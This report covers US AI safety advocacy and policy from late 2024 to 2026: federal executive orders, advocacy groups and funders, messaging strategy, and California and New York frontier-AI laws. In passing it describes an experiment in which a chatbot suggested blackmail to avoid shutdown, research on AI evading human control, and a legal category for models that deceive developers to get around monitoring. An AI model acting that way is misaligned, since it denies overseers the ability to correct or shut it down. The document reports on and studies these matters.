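# AI safety advocacy in the United States after the 2024 election

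## The federal change of 2025 and the groups it affected

AI safety advocacy is organised campaigning for public policy against severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as its use in building biological weapons or a developer's loss of control over it. In the United States, a small set of non-profit groups does most of this work. At the time of the November 2024 election, the main federal policy supporting their aims was Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. Soon after the vote, the Associated Press reported in *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations*, published by ABC News, that Congress had failed to pass any AI bill and had produced only proposals and reports. Republicans won both chambers of Congress, and Donald Trump won the presidency and revoked the order eleven weeks after the election.

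### What the 2023 order required

Most of the demands that Biden's order made on leading AI developers were in section 4.2. The section applied to "dual-use foundation models," a term close in meaning to "frontier models," the field's name for the most capable general AI models of their time. Because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, the drafters used the amount of computation that goes into training it instead. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the section covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

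According to the Federal Register (2023), companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to tell the government about their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), how they guarded the weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until federal guidance on such tests appeared, companies had to include any findings about biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the manipulation of real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. Later bills and laws call the gravest of these dangers catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or injury, or of very large property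 damage, from a frontier model. Each bill or law sets its own thresholds.

These were duties to inform. Nothing in section 4.2 let an official stop a training run or a release.

Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that Congress has renewed and widened many times. Section 705 lets a president collect information from industry for national defence, and agencies had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, sent selected AI companies such a survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). Developers would notify the bureau every quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days and any follow-up within seven, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most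 Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). Developers that refused could face civil or criminal penalties.

Prominent Republicans called this use of the Act unlawful, and the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that an emergency statute should not serve non-emergency purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one, because Congress had defined "national defense" to include matters such as the protection of critical infrastructure. The companies with the best standing to sue seemed unwilling to do so. Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on how officials could use the information, but neither opposed mandatory reporting itself. Bullock expected the requirements to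 last unless the next administration scrapped them.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can generally revoke or change it at will, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. Only Congress can repeal a statute. To withdraw a finished agency rule, officials usually have to go through a new round of public notice and comment. FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a summary of the Service's advice from Trump's first transition, drew the same distinction. The reporting rule was still a proposal in January 2025, so officials could drop it without a new round of notice and comment.

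### The reversal, January to July 2025

The Republican platform of summer 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as hindering innovation and promoting left-wing ideas. *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024), from the free-market think tank R Street, predicted repeal and replacement but expected some of the order's cybersecurity and national-security elements to survive.

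On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order revoking 78 earlier presidential actions, including Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. The preamble to the new order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), discusses diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed this policy. The advisers had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI, and 180 days to produce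 an action plan.

Vice President JD Vance gave the new policy its best-known statement on 11 February, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also argued that the people most eager for regulation are often those who already dominate the market, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. This argument was awkward for safety groups, because some leading developers supported their proposals. It also gave them an opening, since a politician who distrusts large technology companies may not want them to regulate themselves. Vance accepted protecting children from online predators but rejected policing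 adults' opinions.

More than 60 nations signed a summit statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Richards (2025) welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

The administration published the promised plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. According to the National Law Review, the officials primarily responsible for it were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, Trump's "AI and crypto czar"; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan proposed more than 90 federal actions, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025).

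The federal AI Action Plan of 2025 included no replacement for mandatory reporting by frontier developers. Its full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes the Biden order as the forerunner of an "onerous regulatory regime". The plan called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also called for officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations and settled cases for any legal theories or penalties that unduly burdened AI innovation.

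Yet parts of the Plan would have surprised anyone who had read only the Paris speech. The Plan described the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and proposed a research programme on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), control and robustness to attack. It gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that had been the US AI Safety Institute until June, the job of evaluating frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also called for preparation for AI failures, tighter enforcement of controls on chip exports, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The DNA provisions were stricter than the rest. Institutions with federal research money would have to use suppliers that screen their customers, and voluntary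 assurances would no longer be enough.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington safety group, had asked for some of this. In a March comment to the White House, ARI (2025) had defended the AI Safety Institute as a way to keep the president informed about biological and cyber dangers and to examine foreign models, so it responded warmly in July. In ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke, the group's senior policy director, saw many of the provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus and compared the proposed evaluations to drug approvals by the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is generous, because a company may not sell a new drug without approval, whereas under the Plan CAISI would test models "in partnership with" their developers, and no developer had to take part. Nonnecke's objections concerned the sale of advanced chips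 that might end up strengthening China, a requirement that government suppliers offer "objective" language models, and the treatment of the states.

The AI Action Plan said that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations. It called for the White House budget office to ensure that agencies weighed a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds, and for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its own work. But the plan also said that Washington should respect states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". These positions were in tension, and the plan defined neither "burdensome" nor "prudent". Its caution may have been partly a response to the Senate's rejection earlier that month of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action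 Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* noted.

### The groups and their opponents

ARI lobbies both parties in Washington for safeguards on advanced AI. Its president is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Encode began in 2020 as a student movement and depends largely on grants. It campaigns for AI safeguards in Congress and in state capitals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research non-profit best known for a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute has called for a halt to the race toward superhuman systems. Most of its wealth comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum.

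Philanthropists have funded much of this field. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been a major backer of the Center for AI Safety.

The industry itself is a newer source of money. Public First, a political network for which Carson also speaks, supports candidates of both parties who favour binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the money and alliances in AI politics. The gift made the safety side a serious force in elections, but it also lent support to Vance's suspicion of incumbents who ask for regulation.

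The chief opponent in electoral politics is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage lists contributions of $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million together from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The network argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and that a single federal law should replace state laws. The Chamber of Commerce, the established business lobby, is on the same side. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House official most closely identified with this view in 2025, alongside Kratsios and Vance.

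Trump's own position was less clear. During the 2024 campaign he called AI "very dangerous" and "so scary", according to ABC News. After the election, ARI's staff publicly urged him to make Elon Musk his chief adviser on AI, arguing that Musk understood both the risks and the opportunities.

Gage distinguishes the safety groups from several other groups that sometimes side with them and sometimes disagree with them. These include AI ethics organisations and populists on the left and right. Left-wing populists care most about who controls the technology, while right-wing populists distrust large technology companies and favour government action against them.

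### Federal law, state law and the committee room

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules fill a whole field or a state law conflicts with them. Judges presume that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, and legislators often add a savings clause to protect particular kinds of state law. A White House plan cannot preempt state law, which helps explain why the Action Plan uses funding conditions.

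The effect of a federal standard on the states depends on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, illustrates a floor with the Clean Water Act, under which states may require cleaner water than the federal standard but may not allow dirtier water. A ceiling prevents states from going further than the federal standard. Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California could also require an outside audit if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling, even if the rule proved weak. A moratorium on state AI laws is harsher still, because it can stop states from acting without putting any federal rule in place.

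Only Congress can enact any of these general schemes. Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred at most become law. Each bill goes first to the committee responsible for its subject. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. No rule compels the chair to schedule either. Bills usually fail through inaction, because the chair dislikes the bill, party leaders want to use the limited floor time for something else, or several committees share the subject and one of them never acts.

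To become law, a bill needs a majority in the House and, in most cases, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Bills still unfinished when a Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. The bills to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute lapsed this way. R Street described a heated debate over them in November 2024, but the session ended without a law, so the new Trump administration could reshape the institute without Congress.

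Sponsors can try to bypass a committee chair who opposes their bill. A majority of House members can sign a petition to force a bill to the floor, though they seldom do. More often, lawmakers attach their text to legislation that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Both safety groups and opponents of state AI laws can use this route. Republicans chair every committee in the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), so a safety bill without Republican supporters has had almost no chance of a markup.

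### Turning points, November 2024 to December 2026

- 5 November 2024: Trump wins the presidency and Republicans win both chambers of Congress.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179.
- 11 February 2025: Vance speaks at the Paris summit.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.
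- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a state law on frontier models.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.
- During 2026: The White House turns partly toward testing frontier models.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress from January 2027.

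## How safety groups revised their plans and messages

Before the 2024 election, most AI safety advocacy depended on access to people in power. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Many people who entered the field this way later worked in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this approach an "inside game".

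The officials who had written Biden's executive order on AI left office after the election. Safety groups had to decide whether to seek the new administration's support, concentrate on Congress or turn to the states. They also had to choose their arguments and allies, and decide whether to keep working mainly through officials or appeal to the public.

### Advice for a Republican Washington

Two days after the vote, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, published its forecasts in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). It expected Trump to repeal Biden's order, which might end the AI Safety Institute's tests, and to make competition with China the main theme of federal AI policy. It also expected states and foreign governments to regulate more as Washington did less. Most of this came true, although the institute survived under a new name.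 The Center predicted that a patchwork of state rules might burden companies more than federal regulation would, and opponents of state AI laws later made much the same argument.

The Center's hopes for Elon Musk worked out less well. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the Center saw him as an important exception among Trump's technology allies. ARI had similar hopes and urged Trump to make Musk his chief adviser on AI. Musk instead spent his time in government cutting federal spending, and he left in May 2025.

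Safety groups were also advised that winter to look for policies that would both reduce catastrophic risk and serve national interests Republicans already recognised, and to propose nothing that plainly conflicted with those interests. This advice favoured controls on chip exports, better protection of AI companies against foreign theft, and limits on AI assistance with biological or nuclear weapons. International treaties ranked near the bottom because Trump disliked agreements without an immediate benefit to the United States.

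The Action Plan of July 2025 supported much of this advice, since its safety provisions dealt largely with weapons, cyberattacks and chips. The low priority given to diplomacy now looks more doubtful. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 that they had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, tied such talks to American strength, saying they were possible only because the United States was ahead in AI.

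Dean Ball, a policy analyst wary of broad AI regulation, argued more boldly in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He thought Biden's officials had attached nearly every other progressive priority to the subject. His main example was NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which recommends that developers consult environmental groups, civil society organisations and affected communities, among many others. Some state bills had begun to treat the guide as a minimum legal standard. Ball doubted that such a broad approach could produce serious technical work on catastrophic risk, and thought it had persuaded many Republicans that AI safety was a progressive cause.

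He argued that a Republican administration could hire good technical people and let them study the risks in partnership with frontier developers. He called this an opportunity and said he was not predicting it. It would take compromise, and he was unsure whether a left-leaning movement could manage that.

The Action Plan, with its testing body, safety research and narrower NIST guide, looks much like what Ball described. By then, Ball had joined the White House science office and helped draft the plan, so he had some influence over whether his analysis proved correct.

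In the spring of 2026 the White House went further and began to consider an executive order on oversight of frontier models, after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that could speed up complex cyberattacks. CAISI signed new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to press reports cited by the Center for AI Safety, Mythos caused the change of position, and the order under discussion would not make testing mandatory. But more than 60 Trump allies signed a letter from the campaign group Humans First calling for the government to vet all models before release.

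Ball was right that Republicans would engage with the subject, but a dangerous model seems to have influenced them more than any reframing by safety groups. He also wanted less than most safety groups, which sought binding rules, because he regarded catastrophic risk as a scientific concern that did not yet justify strict regulation. His comparison of the parties now looks less accurate. After the midterms, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) described a group of Democrats who had united around safety lobbyists' demands, including independent audits of frontier models. Most of the Republican candidates supported by safety money lost, by Gage's count.

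### Two requests for the Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what the Action Plan should contain. ARI and the Center for AI Policy both framed their responses in terms of national security. ARI defended the AI Safety Institute, while the Center for AI Policy called for mandatory national security audits and stressed the need for third-party oversight.

ARI got most of what it wanted because the plan kept CAISI, the institute's successor, as a tester of frontier models. The Center did not get the audits it wanted, and CAISI's tests remained voluntary.

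This doesn't show that ARI's comment changed the text, since the drafters may have wanted a testing body anyway. But the comparison suggests a limit to the advice about framing. Groups used national security arguments to ask the government to build up its own expertise, and that request was met, but the same kind of argument did not persuade an administration that had just removed a duty on companies to impose a new one.

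### Sponsors and money

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thought the field's mistakes had begun well before the election. In a series of posts in the spring of 2025, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that without dedicated advocates, good policy ideas have almost no chance against political opposition and inertia. He estimated that the field employed three governance researchers for every advocate, a ratio he considered backwards. He thought researchers already understood fairly well why AI developers had poor incentives, but changing those incentives required political work, and most of the research was too abstract to help.

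The usual defence of the ratio is that research is safer to fund, because a useless paper only wastes effort, while a clumsy campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or lead to a bad law. Green-Lowe replied that the field had already done most of the abstract research it needed and that delay was too risky. A later post, *Best practices already exist*, cites an estimate of about 40 safety measures that do not seem hard to carry out, and argues that developers' failure to adopt such measures is a bigger problem than any shortage of new ones.

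Green-Lowe also criticised the choice of allies. He had advised safety groups to insist that the bills they endorsed have sponsors from both parties, a condition that an executive order cannot meet. Some groups had gone to Biden's officials because Congress seemed unlikely to act soon. Green-Lowe thought this was a mistake because the order reduced catastrophic risk only a little and made Republican support for stronger measures harder to win. Under the order, a company could report alarming test results and then release the model anyway. A defender of the order answered that it had drawn attention to safety testing, and that companies have more reason to fix a problem if they must report it.

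The order lasted less than 15 months, which supports Green-Lowe's view that it was fragile. The value of reporting remains unsettled because Commerce never finished its standing reporting rule. In 2025, Green-Lowe found that Republican congressional staff were open to reducing catastrophic risk but unwilling to commit before the administration took a position. Bills therefore need Republican sponsors to advance in a Republican Congress, but having them doesn't guarantee progress, because a committee chair can ignore a bipartisan bill as easily as any other.

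Green-Lowe had a stake in his argument about money, since one of the posts was partly an appeal for funds. The Center for AI Policy lost its funding, and he blamed donors. He said they had relied far too heavily on one person's loss of interest in the group and seemed to have no formal criteria for making grants. Donors to political campaigns have since given much more. Gage reports that safety and populist super PACs together outspent the technology industry's super PACs in the 2026 midterms.

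### What polls say about the message

Majorities in both parties support rules for AI when pollsters ask about them. Ipsos found that more than 60% of Republicans and of Democrats wanted slower AI development and favoured regulation to protect the economy and the public, according to AI Directory's *AI worries rising not top midterm issue yet*. Respondents can easily agree with such questions because they do not have to give up anything else.

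Far fewer voters single out AI when the question is open-ended. When the New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue in October 2026, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important one for their vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Yet in another pollster's survey, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). These results are compatible, because a voter can call many things a major factor but has only one most important issue. Lobbyists can use this broad support to assure politicians that voting for AI rules is safe, but it is weaker evidence that voters will punish politicians who do nothing.

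Extinction seemed a particularly poor subject to lead with. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This helps explain why many groups turned to child safety and jobs. But people may still be quite worried about the risk they rank lowest, and an argument about it may persuade them once they hear it.

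To find out which message persuades best, researchers would have to show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their opinions afterwards. Campaigners more often have view counts. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told a meeting of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This suggests that the title affected how many people watched, but view counts don't measure whether viewers became more worried or more willing to support a law.

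### The move to creators and mass media

Spartz was speaking in Berkeley at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that required about a dozen experienced creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe. Another speaker was Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who had founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. He had concluded that there was now plenty of such research but too few people explaining it to the public, and he advised dropping the technical vocabulary and stating the fear directly.

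Paying creators brought ControlAI, a British safety group, far more views than its own YouTube channel did. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the channel, its videos from 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration reached 1.6 million, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored on the science channel SciShow reached 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute started a media accelerator, which had funded 30 projects, and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

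Sponsors do not necessarily win over the presenter. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said he took a range of views seriously but leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly". Some creators kept to subjects closer to their audiences' lives, including Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, who mostly discusses AI in terms of work and jobs.

The Future of Life Institute also looked for wording that people with different worries could accept. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders all endorsed a declaration with priorities such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The institute labeled its campaigns "pro-human", and its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, called the pro-human movement the winner of the midterms. Wording this broad is vague, since a person can agree to keep humans in charge without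 believing that AI might kill them or supporting any particular rule for frontier developers.

The largest burst of public attention came without spending by any group. It began on 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The heads of several frontier developers then called for a slowdown, which spread the story further, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

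Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, credits timing for the much larger audience reached by a kind of warning that had previously stayed within a small community. AI incidents and a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion had made the stakes seem higher during the year. He also observes that some of the most extreme claims spread furthest. This is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's ranking, since people who worry more about unemployment than extinction may still pay more attention to a story about extinction.

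Public campaigning has also caused difficulties for safety groups. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of AI "doomers". The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence. After Coxon's resignation, many social media accounts began to describe AI safety as a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread this claim, but accepts that well-funded groups are promoting the message about AI risk. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, thought money on both sides had polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights.

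Some people in the field consider these dangers exaggerated. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the idea that the public is a wild force that advocates should hesitate to awaken. She also thinks too little regulation would be far worse than too much. This last view is a judgement about the stakes more than about how campaigns work, and someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could reasonably weigh the risk of a backlash differently.

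### Whether to ask developers to stop

As public attention grew, an old disagreement about the AI companies became harder to avoid. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* had described two camps in the field. One hoped to make the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safe and tended to accept voluntary commitments. The other opposed the race and wanted legally binding standards like those for medicines. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls these labels counterproductive and instead distinguishes between seeking international agreement to stop the race and trying to make the outcome good if it continues.

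In the autumn of 2026 the argument centred on Anthropic, which had long presented itself as the careful developer and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The complaints included $500 billion in computing deals, a safety policy that no longer committed the company to slow down or stop on its own, and a draft federal bill that would have preempted significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted some mistakes but defended the company's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He argued that a developer can raise standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly, and that it has much more influence if its models are among the best. He pointed to Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and to its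 costly safeguards against biological weapons.

The blogger Scott Alexander then criticized a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters believe that safety-minded companies should stop even if their rivals continue, that employees should resign even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if others do not. Alexander prefers a negotiated global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. He places much of his remaining hope in companies that take seriously the problem of alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argues that if those companies stop or lose their most concerned staff, less careful developers will take the lead. He also doubts that SURA would make a global pause more likely.

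Mowshowitz agrees that advocates should prepare for the failure of a global pause. He disputes that a resignation generally makes such preparation worse, and thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander chose a weak version of a unilateral pause. On Irving's account, a company could stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no competitor followed, so Alexander's critics need not ask a company to give up its lead permanently. Irving adds that a promise to pause if others do may be harder to obtain than a pause, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped.

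In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objected on moral grounds that there was little functional difference between the case for backing the "good" developer and the openly nationalist case for American dominance, because both are arguments for one's own side to build dangerous technology first. Alexander replied, in a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment, with backing a leader coming only after those had failed.

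The safety benefit of staying ahead depends heavily on how long a lead the responsible developer would have. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month for alignment research before competitors catch up. If that is right, staying ahead adds very little safety, although CA23 grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' practices. Both sides can cite Coxon's resignation. It drew more attention to extinction risk than years of quiet work inside the companies, but it had that effect partly because colleagues who had kept their jobs agreed with him in public.

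On 18 November the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. Industry super PACs had accused safety groups of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. That accusation is hard to reconcile with a leading safety group's attack on the company shortly before its share sale, but it will persist because of Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First's non-profit arm.

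## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, no state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each had one, while Congress had passed nothing comparable.

State politics explains much of the difference, because Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so a bill did not depend on Republican support. A state law can also have effects beyond the state. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and anyone in the country can read the documents that companies publish online to comply with California's. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs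 landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

After his veto, California governor Gavin Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasised transparency, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. That emphasis gave safety groups a narrower kind of bill to pursue, with support from the governor's own experts.

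### California's SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, based its successor, SB 53, on the report. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property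 damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

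Developers also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller companies only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large companies must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Large companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

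Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign government stole a company's weights, the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt as a result. One category of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

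Employees who work on these risks may report serious concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, while smaller developers have duties but no stated fine for violating them.

In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and organising support. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the session, lists what they gave up to reduce opposition. The amendments removed independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030, cut the maximum fine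 from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and made several kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. According to a previous analysis by the same committee, an earlier version would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final text omits this requirement.

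### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored the bill, and Encode also worked on it. An early version called for outside audits, but legislators dropped them before the vote.

The bill New York legislators passed was still much stronger than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company counted as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, whatever its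 revenue. Developers had to report the theft or escape of model weights if it gave evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt.

WAMC (2025) reported that industry lobbyists pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to remove the ban on risky releases, and she agreed. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Hochul offered to replace the bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate, after which legislators won some stricter terms. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it,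 and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

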